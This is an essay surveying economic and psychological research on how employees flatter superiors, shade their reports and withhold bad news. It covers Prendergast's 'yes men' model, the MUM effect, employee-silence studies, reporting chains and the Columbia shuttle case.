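When an employee matches her report to the boss's opinion, she is engaging in what economists call influence activities, the things people do to affect a superior's decisions. Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Bargaining costs, influence costs, and the organization of economic activity*, made these activities part of a general explanation of why firms are structured as they are. They were responding to Ronald Coase's older theory that people tend to organize economic activity in whatever way maximizes the total wealth of those involved.

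Influence costs arise because managers have discretion. If a director can decide who gets the large office or the interesting project, people who want them will spend time trying to persuade him, and the firm loses that time whoever wins. It can lose more if they persuade him to make a bad decision. He cannot just stop listening, because the people with the most to gain from a decision often know the most about it. One remedy is to limit his discretion, especially over decisions that matter a lot to individuals and very little to the firm. A rule that gives the large office to the longest-serving employee may put the wrong person in it, but it removes the reason to lobby.

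*Subjective evaluation and bureaucratic performance*, a VoxDev article by economists who study Chinese local government, distinguishes productive influence, such as extra effort on tasks the evaluator cares about or can see, from unproductive influence, such as flattering him and doing him personal favours. Productive influence still has a drawback when the visible tasks are not the ones that matter most. Goffman noticed something similar about workers whose customers can see speed more easily than quality.

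*Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior* (de Janvry, He and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomized field experiment among civil servants. It found that they tried to influence their evaluator, partly by shifting effort toward work that he could observe and thought important. They did less of this, and worked better, when they were unsure who the evaluator would be. This fits the view that people study an evaluator in order to match him, which they cannot do without knowing who he is. The experiment is some of the best evidence that the general account holds outside a laboratory, although shifting effort between tasks is different from adjusting a stated opinion to suit the boss.

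Prendergast and Robert Topel examined the evaluator's side in *Discretion and Bias in Performance Evaluation* (1993). A firm gives a supervisor discretion because he knows things about the work that no formula captures. But his ratings will also reflect his own preferences, including favouritism and a dislike of giving bad news, and the firm can't easily separate this bias from his knowledge. Rusinowska and Vergopoulos, in *Ingratiation and Favoritism in Organizations*, have since modelled both sides together. In their model, the worker slants the opinion he gives the manager, and the manager slants her report on his work to the firm.

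### Judging the process, or waiting for results

One objection is that competent bosses judge employees by how they reached their conclusions, or by whether they turned out to be right, rather than by how closely they agree with the boss. A reader of Hanson's post complained that the model is incomplete without some estimate of how good the process behind the employee's answer was.

The objection succeeds when the director can tell careful trials from careless ones. He can then pay the engineer for running good trials, whatever she concludes, and expect her to report 9 months. Many jobs are like this when the boss was once good at the same work. The objection fails when he can't follow the analysis, and it is weaker than it looks when he can partly follow it, because he will probably look harder for mistakes when the conclusion surprises him.

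The economist Andrea Prat also found that an employer who sees an agent's action as well as its consequences can do worse than one who sees only the consequences. Seeing the action can encourage conformism, which leaves agents less disciplined and makes the able ones harder to pick out. A fund manager whose clients see every trade, for example, may avoid a strange-looking purchase that she believes in because she expects them to take it as a sign of incompetence. Prat identified the condition under which seeing the action does harm, and did not argue that employers should never look.

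Waiting for results solves the problem completely if the right number of months is certain to come to light before the director pays the bonus, and if he commits to deducting for the squared gap between that number and the engineer's report. She then does best by reporting 9, her honest estimate. If there is only an even chance that the truth will come out in time, and he otherwise measures the gap from his own opinion, she does best by reporting 7, halfway between her estimate and his opinion.

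The boss does have to pay by a fixed rule. If the engineer is trying to build a reputation as a good judge, she may still shade her report toward what people expect, even though everyone will eventually learn the truth. Bad judges give unusual estimates more often than good ones, so an unusual estimate can hurt her reputation before the results arrive and, to some extent, afterwards.

In many jobs the boss never sees results that he can use to judge an employee, because he acts on what the employee tells him. Levitt and Snyder (1997), in *Is no news bad news?*, studied an agent who receives an early private sign of whether a project will succeed. The principal, the person the agent works for, can obtain this sign at no cost only if she does not then intervene in a way that affects the outcome. If she does intervene, the outcome is weaker evidence of how hard the agent worked at the start,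 which weakens the agent's incentive to work. Suppose the engineer admits that the third trial went badly and the director stops the project. The director has made good use of the news, but he will never see the results he had meant to judge the engineer by. Waiting for results is therefore most practical for forecasts that nobody acts on, such as a prediction of next month's sales by someone with no say over them, and least practical for warnings.

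Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, applied the same objection to whole companies. Writing in a journal of the free-market Austrian school, he argued that firms which run on yes men lose money and tend to go bankrupt, whereas governments get little or no such feedback, and he concluded that the real problem is in government. His argument has some merit, and the civil servants in de Janvry and colleagues' experiment did court their evaluators. But although owners can see from profits how a firm has done overall, a director can't see from them which of last year's forty reports someone slanted. A rival firm that has the same difficulty measuring work also has no advantage. And Westphal and Stern found that flattery helped people get onto the boards of some of the largest companies in America, which do face competition.

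### Laboratory evidence

A direct test of Prendergast's theory would ask people to estimate an unknown quantity, pay them for coming close to a supervisor's estimate, and vary how much they know about that estimate. It would show whether they shift their reports from their honest figure toward the supervisor's. In the nearest experiment, *Ingratiation and Favoritism* (Robin, Rusinowska and Villeval, 2012), people playing managers divided unequal payoffs among workers after seeing the workers' performance on a task and their opinions on various topics. In one treatment, workers could change their opinions after learning the manager's. In another, they could also do this, but chance decided the payoffs, so any change must have had a motive other than money.

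Workers conformed a good deal, and managers rewarded them for it. Workers also conformed less when it cost them more, as the rational account predicts. When the researchers gave managers a less noisy measure of performance, or tied the managers' own pay to performance, relative performance had a larger effect on payoffs. That also fits Prendergast's theory, in which bosses rely on agreement because they have nothing better to judge by.

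Other results fit the liking view better. Managers kept paying workers for sharing their opinions on miscellaneous topics even when they had the better measure of performance, although such opinions are no evidence of effort at a task and a calculating manager had no reason to pay for them. They rewarded agreement most when workers had no means of faking it. *Ingratiation*, the version published in 2014, reports that managers rewarded agreement less when everyone knew that workers could change their opinions strategically. The workers in this experiment behaved much like Prendergast's, while the managers seem to have simply preferred people who agreed with them.

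Whether evaluation leads people to agree may depend on whether the evaluator can punish or reward them. Dvorak, Fischbacher and Schmelz (2020) argued that people who face possible punishment have a reason to conform, and people who face only a possible reward have a reason to stand out. They tested this on factual judgements, preferences in art and a task related to creativity. They used each participant's choices without social influence to predict their choices with it, then looked for departures from the prediction. The results matched the theory. Kim and Ryu reach a similar conclusion by another route. If only the employee knows how good her information is, she may defy an instruction to make others believe that her information is accurate. So the same engineer could distort an estimate in opposite directions for two bosses, telling one who punishes mistakes that the product needs 5 months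 and one who gives prizes for brilliance that it needs 12.

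## The view that bad news is withheld mainly from fear and mistrust

The engineer shades an estimate to earn a bonus, but she may call the failed third trial "a point to watch" simply because she dreads telling the director that it failed. Many researchers who study communication at work think that such fear, combined with mistrust of the superior, is the usual reason employees withhold bad news. If they are right, the director will hear too little about failures even if praise does not influence him and he does not reward people for agreeing with him.

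### The MUM effect

People are reluctant to give bad news outside work too. The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named this reluctance the MUM effect in 1970, from "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". Earlier experiments had found that people soften bad news, but the participants often had other reasons to do so, such as wanting to repair the impression they had made on the recipient. Rosen and Tesser wanted messengers who had no history with the recipient and nothing obvious to gain or lose by speaking.

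The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect* describes an experiment in which participants thought they had come to compare deodorants. While they worked, they overheard that someone called Glenn Lester should call home immediately about some very good news or, in the other condition, some very bad news. When Lester walked in, nine participants in the good-news condition gave him the full message immediately, but only two in the bad-news condition did. People who had heard the bad news took longer to speak, and more of them told him to call home without saying what kind of news it was. Both groups felt equally responsible for passing the message on and were confident that they had understood it.

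The Decision Lab does not give the size of the two groups, so the counts show the direction of the effect better than its strength. People softened the message by passing on a true instruction and leaving out the word "bad", much as the engineer reports that there was a third trial but leaves out how badly it went.

Comparing only good and bad news cannot show whether people are slow to share the bad or quick to share the good. In the last of three studies in Dibble (2008), *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News*, 114 participants had to give a stranger a high, middling or low test score. The lower the score, the longer they waited and the more reluctant they felt. Because they shared the high score sooner than the middling one, part of the difference seems to come from eagerness to share good news. A director might therefore hear about successful trials before failed ones even if the staff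 hid nothing.

### Guilt, blame and sparing the recipient

Psychologists have proposed three main reasons for the MUM effect. Messengers may feel guilty that they are better off than the person they have to tell, fear that the person will blame them or think badly of them, or want to spare the person distress. Only the fear of blame fits the view that subordinates keep quiet to protect themselves.

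Charles Bond and Evan Anderson tested whether messengers care more about how they feel or how they look. They asked participants to give people their test results, and told some participants that the test-taker could see them through a two-way mirror. Participants who thought they were visible delivered bad results more slowly than good ones, while those who thought they were not visible delivered both at the same speed. If guilt or sympathy had caused the delay, it should have appeared in both cases. The hesitation looks like a public display by people who did not want to seem callous.

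Dibble's first study gave similar evidence. In each of 165 pairs of women, one had to tell the other her score on a phony test. Those with bad news waited longer to share it, and waited about as long with close friends as with strangers. In the published version, *Sharing Good and Bad News with Friends and Strangers* (2013), Dibble and Timothy Levine judged that the data fitted self-presentation better than concern for the other person. The women also questioned whether the test was valid, but only when the score was low. An employee can soften a bad result in the same way, by raising doubts about the measurement that she would not have raised about a good one.

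Dibble (2017), in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, later reached a different conclusion. He asked students to imagine that they had accidentally seen a close friend's exam score and that the friend wanted to know it. The 309 students whose answers he analysed were much more reluctant to share a failing score (an average of 5.4 on a seven-point scale) than a passing one (2.3). It made no difference whether the friend asked in person, by text or by email. Dibble then used the students' fears to predict their reluctance. Students one standard deviation higher on fear of distressing the friend were 0.79 standard deviations more reluctant, other fears being equal. For fear of blame the figure was only 0.12, and fear of seeming insensitive had no clear effect.

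This is weaker evidence for kindness than it looks. Dibble's calculation combined students who had imagined good news with students who had imagined bad news. Students have little reason to worry about distressing a friend who has passed, so their fear of causing distress partly reflects which kind of news they had. The students also imagined a friend who already knew them well and could hardly blame them for the exam. A boss may know the messenger less well and could blame them, especially if the messenger ran the trial that failed.

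Still, fear of the recipient cannot be the whole explanation, because people sometimes withhold bad news even when the recipient would never know who withheld it. In *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. People sent on more of the cards with favourable messages than unfavourable ones, though only when the message was important, and not in Madrid.

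### Ambition or mistrust

Subordinates have something to fear from their superiors, and in the 1960s and 1970s organizational researchers studied which subordinates hide the most. William Read (1962) compared managers' views of a subordinate's problems with the subordinate's own views in industrial companies. The more the subordinate wanted to rise, the less accurately the superior seemed to understand those problems. Accuracy also tended to be lower when the subordinate mistrusted the superior. Read concluded that ambitious people filter what they send upward to protect their chances of promotion.

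His method has the advantage that nobody had to admit to hiding anything. But two people can disagree about which problems matter without either concealing anything. An ambitious manager might also solve more of his problems himself, so his superior has less reason to learn about them.

Karlene Roberts and Charles O'Reilly (1974) examined the three causes Read suspected: the subordinate's ambition, mistrust of the superior, and the superior's influence over the subordinate's career. They confirmed that trust matters and found less support for the other two. In their three companion laboratory experiments, participants passed favourable information to someone above them more readily than unfavourable information, and held back more when they did not trust the receiver. The experiments matter because a survey cannot show whether mistrust leads people to hide things or whether people who hide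 things grow wary of being caught.

Later surveys mostly support the emphasis on trust. According to The Decision Lab, Janet Fulk and Sirish Mani questioned more than 300 employees of a public utility, from clerks to managers, about four ways of distorting a message: passing on only some of it, stressing some parts and cutting others short, withholding useful information, and changing what it says. Employees who trusted their supervisor and found him supportive distorted less. Those who were unsure what their job required distorted more, perhaps because they did not know whether it was their place to speak. In *Can we talk?*, Scrimpshire, Lensges and colleagues (2021) surveyed staff of a large healthcare organization over three weeks and found that those who felt empowered by a good relationship with their manager hid less bad news. This link was stronger where there was less fixation on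 the bottom line.

The difference between Read's result and Roberts and O'Reilly's matters for the explanations based on liking and on rational agreement. If people hide bad news to get ahead, the most ambitious should hide the most. If they hide it because they expect unfair treatment, employees with no interest in promotion will hide it too. The evidence for mistrust is more consistent than the evidence for ambition, although people may be more willing to tell a researcher that they distrust their boss than that they are ambitious.

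### What employees say they keep back

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees who were taking part-time business degrees and worked in industries such as consulting, finance and advertising. Thirty-four said that at least once they had felt unable to raise an issue with a superior even though they thought it important. Only about half were generally comfortable speaking up. The subject people most often avoided was the competence or performance of a colleague or boss, which 15 mentioned. Fourteen mentioned problems with how the organization worked, or suggestions for improving it, and 11 mentioned pay.

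Most interviewees gave more than one reason for staying silent. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of people.

| Reason for staying silent | People, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Own inexperience, short time in the job or low rank | 13 |
| Fear of a bad label, such as "troublemaker" | 12 |
| Hierarchical or unsupportive organization | 12 |
| Fear of damaging a relationship | 11 |
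| Belief that speaking up would change nothing | 10 |
| Fear of retaliation, such as losing a job or promotion | 9 |
| Worry about upsetting or harming someone else | 8 |
| Distant or unsupportive supervisor | 8 |

More people worried about what others would think of them than about punishment, and as many as one in four thought that speaking up would be pointless. Milliken and colleagues argue that once people see a colleague as a complainer, they trust her less and stop including her in discussions. She then finds it harder to get their cooperation, and her work and career suffer. One woman said she worried less about promotion than about whether she would "become an outcast in the family".

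Some had learned from experience to keep quiet. One man said he was told to shut up after he raised a concern about company policies, and he became a "yes man" because he could not risk losing his job. Unlike the engineer in Prendergast's model, he did not have to guess his employer's opinion. Others had seen colleagues suffer for speaking up. Of the 34 who had kept quiet, 26 said co-workers knew about the same issue and were also uncomfortable raising it.

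The sample was small and fairly young, and the interviewees were recalling past events. The main question also did not distinguish someone who had kept quiet once in four years from someone who did so every week. People may also be unreliable about their own motives. An interviewee can say without embarrassment that she kept quiet because she was afraid or did not want to hurt a colleague, but it is harder to say that she wanted the boss to like her. The interviews are good evidence that silence is common, but weaker evidence about how much of it comes from fear.

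Managers contribute to the fear, sometimes without knowing it. Morrison and Milliken's *Sounds of Silence* traces widespread silence to managers who feel threatened by criticism, especially from below, and who assume that employees are self-interested and that management knows best. Such managers rarely ask for opinions and tend to see objections as resistance to change. Employees then talk to each other and may come to exaggerate the danger. If someone objects to a plan and soon afterwards misses a promotion, word can spread that the objection was the reason, whether or not it was. Staff may therefore remain frightened even after a fair director replaces an unfair one.

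Bisel, Messersmith and Kelley (2012), in *Supervisor-Subordinate Communication*, call this reluctance at work the hierarchical mum effect. In their account, anyone who brings bad news risks harming a relationship, but a subordinate also risks her income. She has to protect both her own image and her boss's, because he may resent a subordinate who makes him look wrong. He has less reason to protect hers, since both of them expect him to criticize her work. She therefore stays silent or speaks vaguely enough to avoid a confrontation. Bisel and colleagues expect the effect to grow with the difference in rank and the personal distance between the two. Their paper offers propositions to test rather than new data, but it explains why the same person might be blunt with her staff and vague with her director.

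### What layers do

So far the bad news has had only one step to travel. In a large company, the engineer tells a team leader, who tells a department head, who tells a director, and so on. Suppose a problem has to pass through four people, and each of them passes it on with probability 0.8. If their decisions are independent, it reaches the top with probability

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41.

If each of four people in a reporting chain passes on four out of five problems, more than half never reach the top. Softening compounds in the same way. If each person reduces the expected delay to a project by a fifth, a ten-week delay becomes 8 weeks, then 6.4, then 5.1, and finally about 4 by the time it reaches the top.

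People in a real chain probably don't decide independently, because some problems are awkward for everyone. Suppose half of all problems are easy to report and everybody passes them on, while each person passes on an awkward one with probability 0.6. The average probability is still 0.8, and the share of problems that reach the top rises to 56 percent. But only 13 percent of the awkward ones do, so an executive may hear about most problems and still hear about very few of the awkward ones.

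Silence also becomes hard to interpret. Suppose one project in five has a serious problem. If every problem reached the top, an executive who heard nothing about a project could be sure it didn't have one. If 41 percent reach the top, a project she has heard nothing about still has a 13 percent chance of having one.

Another layer of management might also change how readily the people below it pass information on. Economists had reason to expect managers in a taller hierarchy to pass on more ideas, because a manager who knows that others will check an idea after him can send doubtful ones up and let them catch the mistakes. Reitzig and Maciejovsky (2015), in *Corporate hierarchy and vertical information flow inside the firm*, tested this with data from a consumer goods company that had about 50,000 employees. Staff submitted ideas for better products and processes online, and middle managers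 sent an idea to their superiors if they judged that it might be useful beyond their own region.

Across 9,765 assessments, middle managers in more hierarchical business units passed fewer ideas up. The researchers estimated that adding one manager at a unit's second-highest level would reduce the number of ideas passed up by roughly 10 percent. Hierarchy had no visible effect when managers judged whether an idea was useful locally, which did not involve sending it to a superior. This suggests that managers in the more hierarchical units were not simply harder to impress. But the company had only three main business units, so other differences between them could explain part of the result.

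To find out why managers hold ideas back, Reitzig and Maciejovsky ran an experiment with 60 students. In each round, a student saw rough information about ten ideas, five of them good, and could pay to learn the exact quality of up to six. The student then chose which ideas to send to a simulated chain of one or two superiors, and earned more if the organization made fewer mistakes. Some students lost money whenever they sent up a bad idea, a penalty that represented fear of negative feedback. Others paid a fee for every idea they sent, good or bad, which represented the trouble of answering superiors' questions about a decision they no longer controlled.

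Students facing the fee sent up clearly fewer ideas when there was a second superior. The effect was similar for students facing the penalty for bad ideas, but almost ten times smaller and only marginally significant. Reitzig and Maciejovsky concluded that lack of control matters far more than fear. That may be true, and it fits the ten people in the interview study who saw no point in speaking. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don’t Speak Up* also reports three studies in which feeling powerless played a key role in silence. But students could avoid much of the penalty by checking their ideas carefully and could not avoid the fee, so the design made the fee likely to have the larger effect. The penalty was also only a small loss of money in a laboratory, which is a poor substitute for facing an angry boss.

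The ideas in this research were suggestions for improvement, and passing them up hurt nobody's reputation, so the findings might not apply to bad news. If they did, adding another layer would block more bad news than simple multiplication implies. With a fifth person in the chain, the probability of a problem reaching the top falls from 41 to 33 percent if everyone still passes on four problems in five. If the extra layer also makes each of the four people below it 10 percent less likely to report, the probability falls to about 21 percent.

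### Two shuttle disasters

Writers on the MUM effect often use NASA as an example. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman asked people there how likely an engine failure was. According to The Decision Lab, engineers put it between 1 in 200 and 1 in 300, and the head of NASA put it at 1 in 100,000. The Decision Lab thinks engineers probably made their estimates more favourable for their bosses, who probably did the same for theirs.

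That explanation of the gap is a guess. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 400, so if softening alone produced the gap, each of four people in a chain would have had to divide the risk by about four and a half. People who soften bad news out of politeness or fear seldom go that far. It seems more likely that senior managers arrived at their figure in some other way and that nobody below them managed to correct it.

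The loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, left a fuller record of who said what. During its launch in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and struck the left wing. Engineers studying the strike wanted images of the wing taken in orbit. Managers did not obtain them, and on 1 February Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the official inquiry, published its report that August.

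The Board documented three separate requests for images, so the engineers did not simply keep quiet. It also found that mission managers knew about the foam and had largely decided that it might mean a delay for repairs but did not endanger the crew. Engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when normally someone has to prove that it is safe. One of them, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email calling the decision not to seek images wrong and close to irresponsible, but never sent it. He told investigators that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. Members of the team that assessed the damage said they had expected ridicule from peers and managers if they pressed a contrary view.

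That is first-hand testimony of fear and deference. Amy Edmondson, who studies how safe people feel speaking up at work, goes further in *The Fearless Organization* (2018), using Rocha's story as an example of what happens when people do not feel safe. The Board's evidence supports the claim that fear muted the engineers' objections, but it is only an inference that bolder objections would have changed the outcome, because managers had already heard the request and turned it down. In the layers calculation a problem is lost when somebody fails to pass it on, but in the Columbia case the news travelled most of the way, and the people who received it did not think it important.

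The engineers' own briefing is similarly hard to interpret. The Board reproduced an analysis of one of their slides by the information designer Edward Tufte. The slide had a reassuring title and mentioned only near the bottom that the foam was hundreds of times larger than anything in the test data. This looks like upward filtering and had the same effect on the audience, but the slide alone is not enough to tell whether the engineers were softening the news for their managers or just wrote a bad slide.

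### Whether silence is a form of ingratiation

There is a good case for treating silence and flattery as the same behaviour. An employee who keeps quiet so her boss will not think she is a troublemaker cares about his opinion of her, and so does one who praises him. Bisel and colleagues link the two because both protect the superior's image, and Westphal and Stern counted both in their ingratiation score.

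But the MUM effect also appears where ingratiation would achieve nothing. Glenn Lester had no power over the people who met him, and a stranger who finds a postcard will never meet the person it is addressed to. People also hesitate to give bad news to people they have power over. Dibble cites a study in which school principals were reluctant to give feedback to teachers who were performing poorly. The employees who thought speaking up would change nothing were not trying to please anyone either.

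The findings about trust also separate silence from flattery. People who want to be liked have as much reason to flatter a boss they trust as one they distrust, and perhaps more, since a trusted boss is more likely to return the favour. Yet people tell a trusted boss more of the bad news. Silence therefore seems to be a separate behaviour, which can come from the wish to be liked but also from mistrust, resignation or kindness. A scale that adds up compliments and withheld objections will overstate how much a frightened employee flatters.

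A director who suspects flattery can discount a compliment that seems too warm, but if nobody tells him about the third trial, he has nothing to discount. Morrison and Milliken point out that managers may take such silence for agreement.

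## The view that evaluators are seldom fooled

Sceptics think that most evaluators know why a subordinate praises their judgement a month before the annual ratings, and that they discount the praise. Some add that when a supervisor likes an employee and rates her highly, it is usually because she does good work. If both points are right, flattery distorts ratings very little, and people who try it may often do worse than if they had kept quiet, because praise can make a manager suspicious.

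### The ingratiator's dilemma

Jones himself saw this problem, which researchers call the ingratiator's dilemma. The engineer has the most reason to flatter the director when he is about to rate her, but that is also when he has the most reason to doubt that she means it. He would probably believe a colleague from another department who praised the same decision, because she wants nothing from him.

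Some invented numbers show how large the difference could be. Suppose 30 percent of the director's staff admire his decision to start early, and 60 percent of these admirers would say so. Among the rest, 10 percent would praise the decision if they had nothing to gain, and 50 percent would if he were about to rate them. When nobody has anything to gain, 0.30 × 0.60 = 18 percent of the staff praise the decision sincerely and 0.70 × 0.10 = 7 percent praise it insincerely, so 18 of every 25 compliments are sincere. The table gives the chance that a staff member admires the decision, as a director who knew these figures would calculate it.

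| | Nothing to gain | Rating at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Before he hears anything | 30% | 30% |
| After a compliment | 72% | 34% |
| After no compliment | 16% | 26% |

A compliment therefore helps the engineer much less when she needs it most. It still helps a little, because the director thinks there is a 34 percent chance that she admires him, compared with 26 percent if she had kept quiet. So even a director who reasons perfectly leaves his staff a small incentive to flatter him. He also learns less from them, because he knows that many compliments are false but not which ones.

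*Psyched-up to Suck-up* (2016), a study of corporate directors by Westphal and Guy Shani, describes the dilemma in terms of status. The people most worth ingratiating oneself with tend to have high status, and they are also the hardest to win over. This may be because they have more experience with flattery.

Experiments give the sceptics some support. A review by the US National Academies concludes from the work of Jones and others that people do not like someone more for expressing similar attitudes if they think the aim is to manipulate them. In Robin and colleagues' experiment, participants acting as managers also rewarded agreement less once everyone knew that workers could fake it.

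### When flattery backfires

Whether a supervisor sees through flattery depends partly on how well the subordinate does it. Researchers usually divide political skill into four parts: reading people accurately, influencing them easily, building networks and appearing sincere. *Political Skill* (Blickle, Frieder and Ferris, 2018) places the subject within a wider view of organizations in which people's impressions of one another help decide who gets ahead. For flattery, appearing sincere matters most, because a flatterer who seems insincere reveals the motive behind the compliment.

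Treadway, Ferris and colleagues (2007), in *The moderating role of subordinate political skill on supervisors' impressions*, compared what employees of two retail organizations said about their own ingratiation with what their supervisors had noticed. Supervisors were less likely to see ingratiation as manipulative when the subordinate had high political skill. They also rated subordinates lower on interpersonal facilitation (roughly, how well someone cooperates with colleagues) when they thought those subordinates ingratiated more. That is only one part of performance, and the same supervisor made both judgments. A supervisor who already dislikes an employee may mistake ordinary friendliness for manipulation.

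A study of interns gives the sceptics more support. In *When Ingratiation Backfires* (2014), Liu and colleagues predicted that ingratiation would raise the ratings of interns with high political skill and lower the ratings of those without it. Entrepreneur's *Flattery Will Get You Everywhere* reports that only the second prediction held. Supervisors liked the unskilled ingratiators less and rated their work lower. They liked the skilled ingratiators more but did not rate their work any higher. If the liking view fully explained the ratings, the skilled ingratiators should have received higher ones.

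Supervisors can also correct for liking someone. Valle, Kacmar and Andrews (2015) studied 203 subordinates of 59 managers in a state agency. Managers generally gave subordinates they liked higher ratings for performance and for readiness to be promoted, but both links were weaker when the manager thought the subordinate's attempts at influence were insincere. So the director might still enjoy the engineer's company but give that less weight in his ratings.

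Political skill is not always an advantage. Harris, Zivnuska and colleagues, in *The impact of political skill on impression management effectiveness*, studied 173 pairs of supervisors and subordinates, also in a state agency. They measured all five of Jones and Pittman's strategies, from ingratiation to supplication. Supervisors gave politically skilled employees better ratings than unskilled ones when both used any of the strategies heavily, but the unskilled did better when both used them little. Supervisors may read restraint as indifference in a charming person and as modesty in an awkward one, though the ratings alone cannot show that. Jarrett (2015), in *Having strong political skills can be a handicap in the workplace*, describes research by Ingo Zettler and Jonas Lang in which supervisors and colleagues had less faith in the performance of the most politically skilled people, which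 suggests that such people can gain a reputation for being manipulative.

### How much is too much

The most detailed evidence on suspicion comes from new employees. In *The Curvilinear Effect of Newcomer Ingratiation on Leader–Member Exchange*, Wang, Liden and Liu (2025) assume that a supervisor can explain a newcomer's ingratiation, such as compliments, in two ways at once, as an attempt to build a good relationship and as self-interest. They expected the first explanation to strengthen steadily as ingratiation increased, and the second to matter only once the ingratiation became blatant.

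In an initial survey, 54 supervisors in Britain and America each recalled a newcomer who had ingratiated mildly and one who had done so blatantly. For mild ingratiation, 78 percent named relationship-building as a motive, alone or with self-interest. For blatant ingratiation, 90 percent named self-interest, alone or with relationship-building.

They then followed three groups of newcomers in China. Supervisors rated how much ingratiation they had noticed, on a scale from 1 to 7, and newcomers rated the quality of the relationship. In all three groups the relationship was best at a fairly low level of ingratiation and worse above that level.

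| Group | Pairs | Average ingratiation noticed | Level at which the relationship was best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six firms in northern China | 151 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Recruits of part-time MBA students | 155 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| An IT service company | 206 | 5.1 | 3.6 |

In the second and third groups, the average newcomer was already past the best level of ingratiation. As Wang and colleagues expected, suspicion of selfish motives among the MBA students had no clear relationship with ingratiation at the low end of the scale. At the high end, each extra point of ingratiation was associated with 0.87 points more suspicion.

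The curve is weaker evidence against flattery than it looks. One of the three items that measured ingratiation was whether the newcomer "attempted to make me feel good before making his/her request". A supervisor who strongly agrees has already recognized the flattery as a tactic. One who took a dozen well-judged compliments as sincere might give the same newcomer a 2. Wang and colleagues cite research in which subordinates' and supervisors' reports of ingratiation correlate only weakly. They chose the supervisor's report because they wanted to study reactions to ingratiation that the supervisor had noticed. Their results therefore show what happens to people who get caught, but not how many people do. The curve also explained only 3 to 5 percent more of the variation in relationship quality than a straight line did.

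Chief executives in Westphal and Stern's 2006 survey agreed closely with their managers about how often the managers had complimented them. This doesn't show that they recognized the motive, because noticing a compliment is much easier than noticing why someone gave it. They noticed the praise and recommended the managers anyway.

Supervisors also differ in how much they notice. Wu, Kwan and colleagues, in *Ingratiation in the workplace*, surveyed 228 supervisor-subordinate pairs in Chinese firms and found, as Treadway and colleagues did, that supervisors were less likely to notice ingratiation by politically skilled subordinates. Supervisors with high political skill were likely to notice it. The claim that evaluators are seldom fooled may therefore be much truer of politically skilled supervisors than of, say, an engineer promoted to director for technical ability.

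### Liking that the employee has earned

Sceptics also argue that a supervisor's liking for a subordinate may partly result from good work, since people usually like colleagues who are competent and reliable. Psychologists long treated this liking as a source of error in ratings. Varma, DeNisi and Peters (1996), who studied appraisals in a real organization rather than a laboratory, suggested that it need not be a bias for this reason. In a meta-analysis, Sutton and colleagues (2013) found that liking and ratings were strongly related, and also thought that liking might largely reflect real differences in performance.

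A correlation between liking and ratings does not prove favouritism. Suppose employees' true performance correlates at 0.6 with how much their supervisors like them and at 0.6 with the ratings they receive, and that liking has no effect of its own on ratings. Liking and ratings will then correlate at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, because good work produces both. Only a correlation above 0.36 would suggest that liking was adding something. Nobody can run this check reliably in an office like the engineer's, because the only measure of her true performance is another supervisor's opinion.

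Liking does have an effect of its own in laboratory studies, which can hold performance constant. Robbins and DeNisi (1994), in *A Closer Look at Interpersonal Affect as a Distinct Influence*, studied how 83 management students handled information about someone's performance. The students showed what the paper calls an affect-consistency bias, giving more weight to information that fit their existing feelings about the person. In their accounting experiment, Bolino and colleagues controlled how well the confederate performed, and supervisors still rated him higher when he ingratiated.

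Much of the liking that supervisors feel is probably earned, so surveys linking liking to ratings overstate favouritism. But liking gained by flattery can still change how a supervisor interprets an employee's work. A director who has come to like the engineer may remember the two good trials more clearly than the bad one, without realizing that this is generous.

### Why the target is easier to fool than the onlooker

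Readers can see what the engineer is up to with her director partly because they are onlookers. In *Ingratiation*, Vonk explains that observers quickly recognize flattery of someone with higher status because the flatterer's dependence suggests an ulterior motive. The person being flattered also knows about this dependence but is less suspicious. In a 1998 paper, Vonk described the slime effect, in which onlookers distrust and dislike someone who is pleasant to superiors, especially if that person treats subordinates badly.

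In a 2002 paper on why ingratiation works, Vonk attributes the difference between the two points of view to vanity. Most people think fairly well of themselves, so a compliment seems accurate to them and they have little reason to ask what prompted it. The onlooker has no stake in whether the director is a good judge of projects and can think about the engineer's motives instead.

Jones called the result an "autistic conspiracy", using "autistic" in an older sense, for thinking ruled by one's own wishes. The director enjoys being admired, and the engineer may enjoy thinking that the two of them get on, so neither has much reason to examine the conversation closely. Detecting ingratiation takes effort as well as intelligence, and the director, who is best placed to make that effort, would least enjoy discovering it.

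Onlookers are not neutral judges either. In *Observing flattery*, Chan and Sengupta studied people who saw someone else receive a compliment that seemed sincere. On reflection, the observers might think well of the flatterer, but their spontaneous reaction was less friendly because they compared themselves with the recipient. When an engineer flatters her director, her colleagues may roll their eyes because they recognize the flattery, or because nobody has complimented them. So a gap between how the director and his staff see her doesn't measure how far she has deceived him.

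### Flattery that works on people who see through it

Most people think they can tell sincere compliments from false ones, according to Scientific American. Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta, at the Hong Kong university HKUST, tested whether recognizing false compliments protects people by examining what happens when flattery is so obviously bogus that the recipient knows it has an ulterior motive (HKUST, 2010).

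In one of their studies, as HKUST describes it, 55 students read a blatantly flattering leaflet from a fictional department store. The researchers measured both the students' explicit attitude to the store, meaning the opinion they gave when they had time to think, and their implicit attitude, meaning their immediate reaction. Three days later they asked the students again how they felt about the store and whether they would shop there.

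Students' considered opinion of the store was less favourable than their immediate one because they corrected for its motive. But the first reaction persisted, and the American Marketing Association's *Even Phony Flattery Helps Close Deals* explains that the implicit attitude influenced what followed more than the explicit one did. Medical Economics adds that the effect was stronger in students who had first criticized themselves and weaker in those who had first affirmed their own worth. A director with private doubts about his project may therefore be more open to praise for it than a confident one.

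Jones had suggested that people enjoy flattery they see through because it shows they are worth courting. Chan and Sengupta offer a simpler explanation, that people have a basic wish to believe good things about themselves, and flattery appeals to this wish before they have thought about its source.

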